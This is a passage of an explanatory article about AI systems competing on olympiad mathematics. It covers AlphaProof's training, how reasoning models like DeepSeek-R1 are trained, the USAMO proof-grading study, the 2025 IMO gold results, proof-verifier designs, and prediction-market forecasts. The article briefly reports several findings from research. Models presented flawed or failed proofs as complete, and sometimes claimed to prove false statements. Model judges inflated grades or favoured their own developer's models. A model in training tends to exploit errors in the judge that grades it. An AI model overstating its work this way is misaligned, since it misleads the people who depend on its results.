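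This translator got 60% of 50 representative IMO problems right, but only a third of the combinatorics problems. A wrong translation is still useful for practice, because it is a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. AlphaProof attempted either a proof or a disproof of each statement, selected at random. Lean checked the result, and the network trained only on the successes. A scheduler gave priority to problems that the system solved sometimes but not always. The practice phase used the equivalent of 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days, and the translation used slightly more computing power.

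For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains after it receives the problem. Gemini and some simpler programs produce hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. A student stuck on a claim about all n might similarly try n = 2 and n = 3 first. AlphaProof then repeats its training process on the variants and the original together, which takes several days on hundreds of chips.

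AlphaProof solved 33.2% of 258 past non-geometry IMO problems with two minutes on one chip per problem, and 43.7% with 12 hours. Training on variants of the problems raised this to 58.3% but took an average of 500 chip-days per problem. It then solved about three quarters of the number theory and algebra problems but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems. The network's early training may have included English discussions of these old problems, although the team excluded Lean code, so a new contest was a better test.

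### Four problems out of six

The team froze AlphaProof's training and settings before the 2024 problems came out. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. The judges had advised that they cared whether the system could solve the problems, not whether it could translate them. Contestants also receive the paper in their own languages. Problem 5 was so awkward that the experts failed to translate it on the first day.

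This human help probably mattered less than it seems, because in a side experiment the automatic translator succeeded on problems 1, 2 and 6, the same three that AlphaProof solved.

Four of the problems asked contestants to find an answer as well as prove it. For each of these, Gemini produced 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each one. It eliminated 99% of the wrong candidates on problem 1 and 98% on problem 2, but only 7% on problem 6. AlphaProof then spent days looking for proofs for the three problems it solved.

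| 2024 problem | Subject | System | Solving time | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 2–3 days | 7 |
| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof | 2–3 days | 7 |
| 3 | Combinatorics | AlphaProof | Not solved | 0 |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 | 19 seconds | 7 |
| 5 | Combinatorics | AlphaProof | Not solved | 0 |
| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 2–3 days | 7 |

The total was 28 points, one short of the gold cutoff, which 58 of 609 contestants reached. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reported that one problem took minutes to solve and the others took up to three days. AlphaGeometry 2 solved problem 4 in 19 seconds, excluding the time for translation. It added a point E on the line BI so that angle AEB is a right angle, which created the similar triangles that the proof needed.

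One point on either combinatorics problem would have been enough for gold. Students can earn such a point for partial progress, but AlphaProof produces only complete proofs. Under the students' time limit, however, the system would have scored 7 points, all for problem 4.

The solution to problem 6 was the most impressive, since only five contestants solved that problem. Christiano had separately given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, but this solution wouldn't have counted even without the time limit. Under his rule, problem 3 counted as the hardest whenever it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. This was the case in 2024, although problem 6 was actually the hardest. Christiano had said that he would rather choose the hardest problem after seeing the exam, but had settled for a rule fixed in advance.

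### What could be used elsewhere

The trained AlphaGeometry model is useless outside plane geometry, but its training method is less restricted. Trinh and colleagues list what another subject would need:

- definitions of its objects that a computer can work with
- a way to generate random starting assumptions
- an engine that derives consequences from them
- a way to trace each consequence back to the assumptions it needs

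The paper shows how a proof of an inequality from the 1964 IMO fits the same pattern. Combinatorics lacked good versions of the first two ingredients, and building an engine takes deep knowledge of the subject. Few subjects outside mathematics have an engine that can derive reliable conclusions from random assumptions, so nobody could use this method to generate 100 million true statements about medieval history, for example.

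AlphaProof can attempt any problem that someone can state in Lean. It solved 56.1% of a set of problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate contest whose problems include university topics such as analysis and linear algebra. It still depends on Lean to check its proofs, and Lean can't check whether a chemistry experiment was well designed.

Hubert and colleagues accept that contest problems differ even from research mathematics, because they use a fixed stock of concepts, while research mathematicians also have to invent new ones and judge which are interesting. They add that most academic groups couldn't afford the training. During the project, the team also wrote about 100 elementary theorems and some new tactics for Lean, and Mathlib has since adopted many of them.

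The idea easiest to reuse in other systems is to let a model practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. Laboratories train general reasoning models in a similar way, often by checking only the final answer, which requires no formal proof. The 2024 system also already used a general model, Gemini, to translate the practice problems, guess the answers and invent the variants, so the system as a whole was narrower than some of its parts.

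The geometry work contains one small piece of evidence about transfer. Chervonyi and colleagues trained some of their models from scratch and others from versions of Gemini already trained on mathematics in ordinary language. The two kinds learned slightly different skills from the same geometry data, and a search that used both solved more problems. The earlier mathematical training evidently changed how the models did geometry, but this is far from showing transfer between geometry and a subject like biology.

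Google DeepMind also tried a Gemini-based system that reasoned in ordinary language on the 2024 problems. The company described the results as promising but published no score. A year later, Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, announced a gold-medal result for a system that also reasoned in ordinary language.

### How the forecasts moved

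The silver result immediately affected *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the Manifold market based on the Christiano and Yudkowsky bet. One trader linked to a news story about a silver-level result. The publisher had already retracted the story, perhaps because it broke an embargo. Another trader linked to the official announcement and wrote "It's over". Manifold's labels beside these two comments appear to show rises of 20 and 30 percentage points in the market's probability, though the rises may overlap.

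In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a general reasoning model, and a trader who spent 1,000 units of play money on shares commented that doing well at contests apparently took no special mathematical training. The price was then around 70%. In the discussion on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, sceptics pointed out that the 2025 exam might not suit machines, that Google DeepMind might not enter, and that cutting days of computing to four and a half hours might be hard. Two traders rightly took gold seriously but wrongly expected a language model to be at most a component of the winning system, and one of them was watching AlphaProof closely.

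The AlphaGeometry 2 paper, published in February 2025, confused some traders. One posted that the system had solved 84% of IMO problems from 2000 to 2024, then corrected this to geometry problems only. Another thought the paper described an improved system before realising that it was the one from the previous July. Traders therefore learned little from the paper about progress since the silver medal. Someone on Manifold also remarked that combinatorics was the real obstacle.

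In spring 2025 the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* put the probability at 82%. A doubter there argued that AlphaProof couldn't do combinatorics, had arguably been lucky that problem 6 was a functional equation, and had needed days of computing time. By 12 July 2025, three days before the contest began, the probability had fallen to 45%.

Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano wrote in the market's comments that the 2024 result closely matched what he had imagined, a theorem prover that could handle geometry, functional equations and the easier problems. He estimated that such a system would win gold in 10–20% of years. He put public progress near the 90th percentile of his expectations. He also thought he had made the common mistake of overestimating how hard tasks in his own field were, and that wanting to stay consistent with his first, more extreme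 guesses had kept his final forecast too low.

Forecasts for the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize, which requires entrants to share their work, were more cautious. In early July 2025, Metaculus gave these probabilities for the year in which someone would win the main prize:

| Year | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 17% |
| 2026 | 32% |
| 2027 | 23.8% |
| 2028 or later | 35.8% |

These probabilities add up to 108.6%, so they are only a rough guide. Scaled down to 100%, they imply about 16% for 2025, roughly a third of the 45% on Manifold a week later for any AI. Forecasters evidently thought a closed system was much more likely to succeed in time, which made sense when the only silver-level system had come from a company with thousands of chips available.

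Forecasts for public language models fell in between. In March 2025, the median forecast on the Metaculus question *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* was 21 November 2025. By July it had moved seven weeks later, to January 2026. Only 15 people had made forecasts by March, so a few people changing their minds could have moved the median that far.

### The $500 bet

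The even-money bet from early 2023 was a $500 wager with Michael Vassar, made on Twitter, that an AI would win IMO gold by 2026, whether or not its code was open. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had recently said that GPT-4 could do simple reasoning but that people were still better at it. The man who bet on AI thought that once it could beat people at mathematics, there would be nothing else fundamental at which people were better. He wanted those who disagreed to say so in advance, so that they would have to notice if they turned out to be wrong.

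He divided reasoning into intuition, which supplies a first guess, and search, which improves on the guess by thinking for longer. He argued that language models could already learn good intuitions about almost anything, but their search was primitive. They wrote out one attempt and, if it failed, started over. An AI that won gold would have to search well, and it could then apply that ability to other tasks, given suitable experience and feedback.

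AlphaProof fits half of this argument very well. It combines a network's guesses with a tree search that keeps its partial work, and more search let it solve more problems. After the silver result, the author thought he would very likely win the bet. But AlphaProof's search works because Lean checks every step, and most tasks outside mathematics have no such check. One reply to the bet had already argued that mathematics is unusually easy for machines because they can practise against a proof checker, so success there needn't show much about their other abilities. Another commenter expected AIs that were excellent at mathematics but incompetent at most practical tasks, just as a superhuman Go program can only play Go. The 2024 system was much closer to that description than to a general reasoner.

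Others objected that mathematical research differs from the olympiad. One said that proving a major theorem independently takes quite different abilities. A former member of South Korea's IMO team explained that the organisers choose problems that students can solve in the time available, usually in a page or less. Contestants also know that a solution exists, whereas a researcher may be trying to prove something false.

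A participant with experience of both kinds of work thought this last difference mattered little to a machine, which could look for a proof and a disproof in parallel, at most roughly doubling the work. AlphaProof later trained by attempting both proofs and disproofs. The participant thought time was a bigger obstacle. He estimated that the hardest research problems take 100 to 1,000 times as long as olympiad problems. At an hour and a half per olympiad problem, that is 150 to 1,500 hours, or between a month and most of a year of full-time work. He still thought the olympiad was fairly close to what working scientists do, and that 1,000 to 10,000 times more computation could close the gap if someone also built the data and feedback for each kind of research.

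## General reasoning models and the doubts before the 2025 Olympiad

AlphaProof needed Lean to check its proofs, whereas the general reasoning models released from September 2024 wrote theirs in ordinary language. By early 2025, the best of these models could beat almost all students on contests that require only numerical answers. But when experts graded proofs by such models that March, the first six models tested all scored below 5%. Forecasters had to decide which result better predicted performance at the July olympiad.

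### How reasoning models learn

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The method starts with an ordinary language model and a large set of questions with known answers. The model writes 16 attempts at each question, putting its working first and its final answer in a fixed place. A simple program compares that answer with the correct one. An attempt earns one reward for a correct answer and another for following the format, but the working itself is not graded.

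The training program then compares each attempt with the others in its group. If an attempt's reward is r, its advantage is

A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and ignore the format reward, so that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, which gives each right attempt an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program then makes the text of the right attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely, while limiting how much the model changes at once. If all 16 attempts are right, or all 16 wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The useful questions are therefore those the model solves only sometimes, which AlphaProof's scheduler also favoured.

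DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, for 10,400 rounds of 32 questions, with 16 attempts at each question, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American contest with whole-number answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its working also grew longer without being told to, and it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same solution. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added training on readable examples.

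More computing at answer time helps too. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives these results for the 2024 AIME:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, an ordinary language model | 12% |
| o1, one attempt | 74% |
| o1, most common answer of 64 attempts | 83% |
| o1, best of 1,000 attempts according to a trained scorer | 93% |

Contamination probably inflates some of these scores. In *MathArena*, Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) compared models' results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, using students' results to adjust for difficulty. Most models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher on the 2024 contest than their 2025 results would suggest. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, a less famous high school contest, where the best models also outscored the top students. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.5% on the 2025 HMMT, while the top 1% of participants scored 66.8%.

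### Why answers improved before proofs

Problem 5 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) illustrates how far an answer can be from a proof. Write C(n, i) for the number of ways to choose i things from n. Contestants had to find every positive whole number k for which

[C(n, 0)ᵏ + C(n, 1)ᵏ + … + C(n, n)ᵏ] / (n + 1)

is a whole number for all positive n.

When n = 2, the expression is (1 + 2ᵏ + 1)/3, which gives 4/3, 2, 10/3 and 6 for k from 1 to 4. It is a whole number only when k is even, because 2ᵏ leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 3 when k is odd and 1 when k is even, so this case rules out every odd k. Trying a few larger values of n soon leads to the guess that every even k works. The guess is correct, but most of the difficulty lies in proving it for all n.

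Training that rewards only final answers gives a model as much credit for a correct guess as for a proof. Over millions of attempts, this encourages the model to spot patterns, skip awkward steps and generalize from small cases. These shortcuts are sensible in a contest like the AIME, which grades only final answers.

Rewarding good proofs instead requires a way to identify them. Lean can check formal proofs, but no program is similarly reliable for proofs in English. Another language model could judge them, but DeepSeek avoided trained judges for reasoning tasks because a model in training tends to learn to exploit their errors. A program also can't pick the most common proof from 64 attempts, as it can with numerical answers, because the proofs will all read differently and may all contain mistakes.

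### The USAMO test

The USAMO has the same format as the IMO and is about as hard. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave its six problems to reasoning models within hours of the problems' release, before any laboratory could have trained on them. Each model tried every problem four times. The researchers told the models in the prompt that human judges would grade the proof and that merely stating the result wasn't enough.

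The four judges had all been on a national IMO team or reached the last stage of selection for one. They wrote a marking scheme for each problem, with points for partial progress, and practised on three problems from the year before. Two judges marked each solution independently. The judges didn't know which of the first six models had written a solution, but anonymity was incomplete for the five models that the team added later.

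| Model | When graded | Points out of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | Later | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Later | 10.3 |
| o3 | Later | 9.1 |
| o4-mini | Later | 8.0 |
| Grok 3 | Later | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original | First round | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | First round | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | First round | 1.5 |
| QwQ | First round | 1.2 |
| o1-pro | First round | 1.2 |
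| o3-mini | First round | 0.9 |

The six models in the first round wrote 144 solutions, and none received full marks. Faulty logic was the most common error. Claude 3.7, for example, proved a statement for one case and then used it for every case. The judges also recorded unproved assumptions, hopeless strategies and miscalculations, although most models were good at algebra. o3-mini often called an essential step "trivial" and moved on. A model that chose a wrong approach usually used it on all four attempts.

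Some errors came from the models' training. Many models put a final answer in a box even when the problem asked only for a proof. On problem 5, Alibaba's QwQ worked out that even numbers satisfy the condition, then boxed the single number 2. Other models checked a few small cases and claimed that the pattern always held.

The models nearly always presented their solutions as complete, whereas students who can't solve an olympiad problem usually know it. Only two attempts, both by o3 on problem 2, included an admission that there was no rigorous proof. For research use, this is more worrying than the low scores, because an expert has to read every proof to find the wrong ones.

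Petrov and colleagues also tried replacing the human judges with language models, giving them the marking scheme and a correct solution. o3-mini gave QwQ's proofs 23.8 points, where the humans had given 1.2. o4-mini came closer to the human marks but favoured models made by OpenAI, which also made o4-mini. A model trained on o3-mini's marks would have learned to write flawed proofs that looked convincing.

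Scores rose quickly after the first round. A trader on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, a market on the 2025 Olympiad alone, pointed to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 25%. Another was suspicious because the model was tested on 2 April, after the problems had appeared in a contest on 19 and 20 March. Contamination is unlikely, because two weeks is very little time for a company to add new problems to a model's training. It is harder to rule out for the May version of DeepSeek-R1, which came out ten weeks after the March contest.

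In May, Google claimed a score of 49% for Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that uses more computation when answering. Epoch AI notes that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 on Chen's difficulty scale, slightly harder than a typical problem 2 or 5. A year after the first test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). The same paper reports, however, that models still often claim to prove false statements when the statements come from current research.

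### Public models on the 2025 IMO

Balunović and colleagues, whose group overlaps with the USAMO team, ran a similar test as soon as the 2025 IMO problems came out. This time they were more generous, letting each model choose its best proof through the knockout tournament described earlier. They repeated the process four times, and two judges again marked each chosen proof. The table lists the problems in their intended order of difficulty, with scores averaged over the four runs.

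| Model | P1 | P4 | P2 | P5 | P3 | P6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.3 |
| o3 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| o4-mini | 1.1 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| Grok 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 2.9 |

A student needed 19 points for bronze and 35 for gold. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, later scored 16 on the same test and also missed bronze. One judge who looked at some unselected proofs estimated that scores would have fallen below 10% without the tournament.

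Gemini unexpectedly did best on problem 3, normally one of the two hardest, and got almost no points on problem 1, the easiest for people. Problem 3 was unusually easy that year and can be solved by persistent substitution. Problem 1 combines counting with geometry, and the key step is to see that removing one line from a triangular pattern leaves a smaller copy of it.

These results gave anyone forecasting gold only a lower bound on what models could do. They covered public models, while a laboratory might have a better model in-house and far more computing power to use on each problem. Even the public models may have been capable of more. Epoch AI mentions a professor's claim to have reached gold standard with Gemini 2.5 Pro and a better scaffold, though nobody had verified it independently.

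### How the market price fell

OpenAI announced its gold-standard score on 19 July. In the discussion that followed, people who had watched the main Manifold market on the bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky recalled that its price had been around 85% earlier in the year, was still about 50% a week before the announcement, and stood at about 26% just before it. Another participant remembered a final price nearer 40%.

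A fall of this size needs explaining, because the models were improving throughout. An AI could win this gold only on the July exam, so the passing of spring alone was no reason for the price to fall, as it would be for an event that could happen on any day before the deadline. Traders must have been reacting to news, or to the lack of it.

One participant recalled that the market price began to drop quickly after the USAMO, when nobody was reporting high scores. On Manifold, traders tried to explain why models that scored below 5% on the contest had done well on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems with short answers. Some suspected contamination. Another trader argued that training on short answers teaches models shortcuts that fail in a proof, which now looks like the right explanation. He concluded that the best hope for proofs was a system like AlphaProof.

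Traders on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* also disagreed about what money spent on computing could achieve. One asked which problems OpenAI's next model would still fail if the company spent a million dollars on computing. Someone replied that it would probably still fail on several types of problem, which would be enough to miss gold.

According to the participant who remembered 26%, traders also gave substantial weight to the possibility that no laboratory would enter, and the lack of any news of an attempt pushed the price down in the final week. In hindsight, the lack of news was weak evidence that no laboratory would try. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that OpenAI never entered the contest but ran the problems itself, after its model had done well on related tasks. Google said the IMO's board had also asked laboratories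 to hold back their results until independent experts had checked them and the students had celebrated.

One trader bought at around 20% and made a small profit in play money. He was generally sceptical that language models would produce original research, but he thought olympiad problems needed hard proofs by routine methods, without new concepts. He therefore expected the date of a gold medal to depend mainly on how much effort a laboratory made. His bet is a reason not to treat the price as a measure of general faith in AI.

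After the announcement, some participants argued that the low price had been irrational. They said that a model that already gets 30% on a test can evidently do that kind of task, so a much higher score should follow soon. They thought people had estimated the remaining time by imagining how long a student would take to go from 30% to gold. The argument has some merit, but the evidence available in early July didn't point clearly to gold. One participant calculated that a combination of Deep Think and AlphaGeometry could have been expected to score 58%, or about 24 points, which is a comfortable bronze. Reaching the 35 points needed for gold took a further improvement that no public result had shown.

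### Ability, attempt and acceptance

The doubts concerned different things, and a price combines them. For a forecast of gold to come true, some laboratory must have a system that is good enough, it must try the problems under the rules, and whoever settles the question must accept the result:

P(gold) = P(ability) × P(attempt, if able) × P(acceptance, if able and attempted)

Shortly before the contest, Christiano explained in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* what he would accept as a gold medal. Developers had to finalize their software, hardware and settings before seeing the problems. The system had 4.5 hours for each day's paper. It could write many drafts, but it had to choose one proof per problem to submit. A company couldn't run a hundred systems and report whichever won, though one system could divide its computing among a hundred approaches if it chose among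 them automatically. There was no partial credit, so a system would need five complete solutions to reach the 2025 gold cutoff.

He was more relaxed about grading, expecting companies to mark their own proofs and willing to accept their verdict if it looked defensible. A company that followed the rules was therefore fairly likely to have its result accepted. But traders couldn't be sure that Yudkowsky would judge by the same standard, since he had originally spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano said he would have given 10% instead of 8% if laboratories had until the end of the year to attempt the 2025 paper.

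Other markets were much stricter. One trader on Manifold noticed that real-money markets put the chance at 30% while Manifold had it at 70%. Another guessed that the real-money markets covered only open-source AI. The rules of one such market, *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, support his guess. Its headline question was whether any AI would win gold, but the market relied on the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize to settle it, and both exclude closed systems. A trader could therefore be certain that Google would succeed and still sensibly bet on no.

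The following numbers are invented for illustration. Early in the year, a typical trader puts each of the three factors at 95%. By mid-July, Clara doubts that any laboratory will try, and Dev, who has read the USAMO study, doubts that any model is good enough.

| Illustration | Ability | Attempt | Acceptance | Chance of gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical trader, early 2025 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 86% |
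| Clara, mid-July | 95% | 29% | 95% | 26% |
| Dev, mid-July | 29% | 95% | 95% | 26% |

Clara and Dev would trade at the same price, but they have almost opposite views of AI. If July passed without an accepted gold, Clara would still think it about 93% likely that some laboratory had the ability, because she never expected an attempt. Dev would lower his estimate to about 4%, because he would take the silence as a sign of failure. If a gold did come, Clara would learn mainly that companies were more eager to compete than she had thought, while Dev would have to change his mind about what the models could do.

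## Gold in 2025, perfect scores in 2026, and how the questions were settled

OpenAI announced on 19 July 2025 that a general model had solved the first five of the six IMO problems in ordinary language, and Google DeepMind announced the same result for its own model two days later. Each scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold cutoff. The laboratories were evidently willing to try for gold and able to reach it, but it was less clear whether a given forecasting question should accept the results, because outsiders had checked one much more closely than the other.

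### Two scores of 35

Alexander Wei said that OpenAI's experimental reasoning model read the official problem statements and worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof separately, then agreed on a score. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the IMO was not involved in this marking, whereas Google DeepMind's equal score was officially certified.

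IMO coordinators marked the proofs from Google's model, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, called it the first official gold-level grading of an AI system, in a statement quoted by Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI. The contest first worked officially with AI developers in 2025, according to The Express Tribune. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, said the graders had found most of Google's solutions easy to follow.

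OpenAI's proofs were harder to read. Ernest Davis, who once came sixth in the US olympiad, compared them to a talk by an unpractised speaker who keeps muttering that he is on the right track. Style can affect a mark. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* explains that a clean proof along expected lines takes little time to mark. With a messy or unusual proof, the coordinators must work out whether it is valid, then agree on a standard deduction for each kind of gap. Losing one point on any of its five proofs would have left OpenAI with 34 points and a silver.

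Both companies published their proofs, so any mathematician can look for such a gap, but nobody outside the companies can check how the models produced the proofs. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reported that, according to Dolinar, the IMO couldn't validate the methods, the amount of computing, the absence of human help or whether the results were reproducible. Google's score is official, but its account of the conditions, like OpenAI's, is unverified.

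The companies said little about their methods. Google's Deep Think follows several lines of thought in parallel and combines them before it answers. Google gave it extra thinking time and trained it by reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving. OpenAI's Noam Brown attributed its model's performance to new general techniques for tasks whose results are hard to check. He said the model worked for hours, whereas o1 had worked for seconds. He also said that OpenAI had collected high-quality mathematical data and trained on it, so the model had some special preparation in mathematics even though the techniques were general.

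Terence Tao, a mathematician and former IMO gold medallist, asked people to imagine similar changes to the contest for human students. The students might get several days per problem, work as a team of six, or submit only the best of six solutions. A team that did badly could withdraw without telling anyone. Tao thought that students who might not win bronze under the normal rules could reliably win gold under some of these.

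The 2025 models' makers said they worked within the students' time limits, and nobody had to translate the problems for them. But the models could write many drafts and submit the best, and a laboratory that failed could keep quiet about it. One reply to Tao was that nearly all students would still score close to zero with most of these advantages, so the details matter mainly for comparing AI systems. That seems right for the broad question of whether models had become good at olympiad problems. Epoch AI doubted that the five solved problems were hard enough to be informative.

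Neither system solved problem 6. OpenAI's model produced no solution to it, and Wei said the model could tell it didn't have one. If his description is accurate, this was an important improvement on the models tested on the USAMO in March, which had almost always presented failed attempts as complete proofs.

### Formal provers and public models

Some companies were still working on formal proof, the approach behind AlphaProof. ByteDance's Seed-Prover and Harmonic's Aristotle both use Lean, which can check a proof without a panel of medallists. Brown said the IMO had invited OpenAI to take part in a Lean version of the 2025 contest about two months before it was held. OpenAI declined because it was focusing on general reasoning in ordinary language.

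*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) credits Seed-Prover and similar systems with steady gains on standard collections of formal problems, but treats natural-language proof as the major advance of the 2025 IMO. Formal provers have also been used to check proofs written by general models. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro wrote proofs for several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Aristotle, a narrower system, verified them by putting them into Lean.

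Public models could do more than their first scores suggested. Huang and Yang built a scaffold that makes a model write a proof, look for faults in it and revise it. They reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problems 1 to 5 of the 2025 IMO this way. In the test by Balunović and colleagues, the same model had averaged only 13.3 points, even though it could choose the best of 32 drafts.

Choosing among drafts helps only if one of them is already good, but revision can fix a proof that has a promising idea and a gap in the argument. This may explain much of the difference between 13 points and 35. Some of the difference may also come from the marking, because Huang and Yang checked the solutions themselves, while Balunović and colleagues used two independent judges per proof.

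In November 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a language model trained specifically to write and check proofs. Its weights are open, so anyone can download and run it. DeepSeek presented its performance on the 2025 IMO as one of the main results. The model falls somewhere between a narrow solver and a general model, because it reads and writes ordinary English but was trained heavily on one kind of task.

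### How a model that grades proofs improves one that writes them

DeepSeekMath-V2 addressed the problem that had held back earlier models. A computer can easily check a final answer, but not a proof in English. DeepSeek trained a generator to write proofs, a verifier to grade them, and a meta-verifier to check the verifier's judgements. NVIDIA borrowed much of this design for its entry to the 2026 IMO, which Moshkov and colleagues describe in detail.

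Training starts with examples of grading. A verifier reads a proof, without a reference solution to compare it with, and gives one of three scores:

- 1 for a complete and correct proof
- 0.5 for a proof that is right overall but has minor errors or omissions
- 0 for a fatal error or a serious omission

The verifier also writes a criticism. Since it may object to a sound step, the meta-verifier assesses whether its judgement is reliable. NVIDIA collected about 415,000 examples covering 15,818 problems. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had generated most of the examples. Of the total, 236,360 were examples of grading, 58,543 were first attempts at a proof, and the rest showed how to revise a proof or check a grade. NVIDIA trained one version of its model on all the examples.

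NVIDIA trained another version by reinforcement learning, which is where grades start to shape the writing. The model attempts each problem 16 times, and a judge scores every attempt. In DeepSeek's design, the reward is essentially

α × (score for the proof) + β × (score for the model's own assessment of the proof)

The second term encourages a model to acknowledge its mistakes. NVIDIA set α to 1 and β to 0, so it rewarded only the proof.

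If 4 of the 16 attempts score 1, 4 score 0.5 and 8 score 0, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.41. The formula from DeepSeek-R1 then gives the complete proofs an advantage of +1.51, the nearly complete ones +0.30 and the failures −0.90. Training makes the model much more likely to produce the complete proofs, slightly more likely to produce the nearly complete ones, and less likely to produce the failures. A correct answer with a broken argument counts as a failure under this scoring, while training on final answers would have given it full marks.

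As with DeepSeek-R1, the useful problems are those the model solves only sometimes, so NVIDIA used 9,597 problems that its original model had solved in one, two or three of four attempts.

NVIDIA's system also used the verifier during the contest. It began each problem with 384 proofs, written by the original model and the two specially trained versions. The prompts suggested different strategies, such as looking for a counterexample or proving a smaller result first. Each of the two trained versions then graded every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 scores were 1. If it accepted none, it took up to 16 of the best proofs, added the criticisms, and prompted for 192 revisions. It repeated this for up to eight rounds.

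Requiring 16 perfect scores is probably less strict than it seems, because the judgements came from two versions of the same model, which are likely to miss the same mistakes. If the judgements were independent, a faulty proof with an even chance of passing each time would pass all 16 only once in 65,536 tries.

At the 2026 IMO, NVIDIA's verifier and a separate jury of language models that graded the proofs afterwards both put the system's total at about 32 points. The official graders gave it 30. Both sets of models scored problems 3 and 6 too high, where the officials gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that the models shared a blind spot. The two-point error is small compared with o3-mini's in the USAMO study, but it was twice the margin by which NVIDIA's system reached gold.

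### The questions about public models

Neither system that scored 35 points in July 2025 was available to the public. OpenAI said it wouldn't release a model that strong at mathematics for several months, and Google planned to give its model to selected testers before paying subscribers. So the announcements didn't settle Jacob Pfau's Manifold question, *Will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on IMO before 2026?*

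Pfau's rules required the model to be publicly available, at least through an API, though its weights could stay secret. The model could use any scaffold, search method or program, but not the internet. To guard against contamination, the rules allowed an older IMO paper only if the developers said it wasn't in the training data, or if someone else found compelling evidence that it wasn't.

Systems with several parts were harder to classify. A language model joined to a separate prover would count only if the prover used parameters that had also been trained on ordinary text. If reports about a closed system were unclear, Pfau allowed himself up to a year to decide. He might have needed that time for AlphaProof, whose network was trained first on code and mathematical writing, then on formal proofs.

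The system also had to finish within nine hours in total. One trader objected that students get four and a half hours each day and can't carry time over from an easy day to a hard one. Pfau agreed that this gave AI an advantage but kept the rule simple, because he worried that otherwise nobody would run a test that met his exact conditions. He mainly wanted to exclude publicity stunts in which a company used an absurd amount of computing power on six problems.

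A time limit does little to prevent that. A commenter estimated that a model generating 25 tokens a second would produce about a million tokens in nine hours, which would have cost $15 with GPT-4. NVIDIA's 2026 system produced 2.31 billion tokens in its contest run by working on many proofs at once.

The chance of a yes on Manifold rose from 12% in July 2025 to 91% by mid-December because of DeepSeek's result. A trader who bought heavily called the result a "crazy upset" and argued that the model had finished its general training before the contest, and that DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained on the problems it was using as a test. On 2 December, Manifold recorded Pfau's reply that the result would very likely count, though he still wanted to check that DeepSeek hadn't generated practice questions based on the 2025 contest problems. Manifold's automatic summary names the model as DeepSeek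 R1, but the timing suggests it was DeepSeekMath-V2.

Closed systems had solved five problems months before the jump from 12% to 91%, so the jump is weak evidence about the difficulty of the mathematics. Someone still had to publish a good enough model. Huang and Yang's scaffold arguably met Pfau's rules already, since it used a public model and the rules allowed any scaffold, but the trader's surprise in December suggests that he didn't consider the question settled.

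Metaculus asked when a public language model would reach gold. The median forecast from 15 forecasters was 21 November 2025, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 21 June 2025 to 25 August 2026. The forecasters also gave a 7.1% chance that it would happen after the start of 2030. If DeepSeekMath-V2 counts, the median was right to within a few weeks, but with a spread of 14 months, this was partly luck.

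### The Christiano and Yudkowsky market

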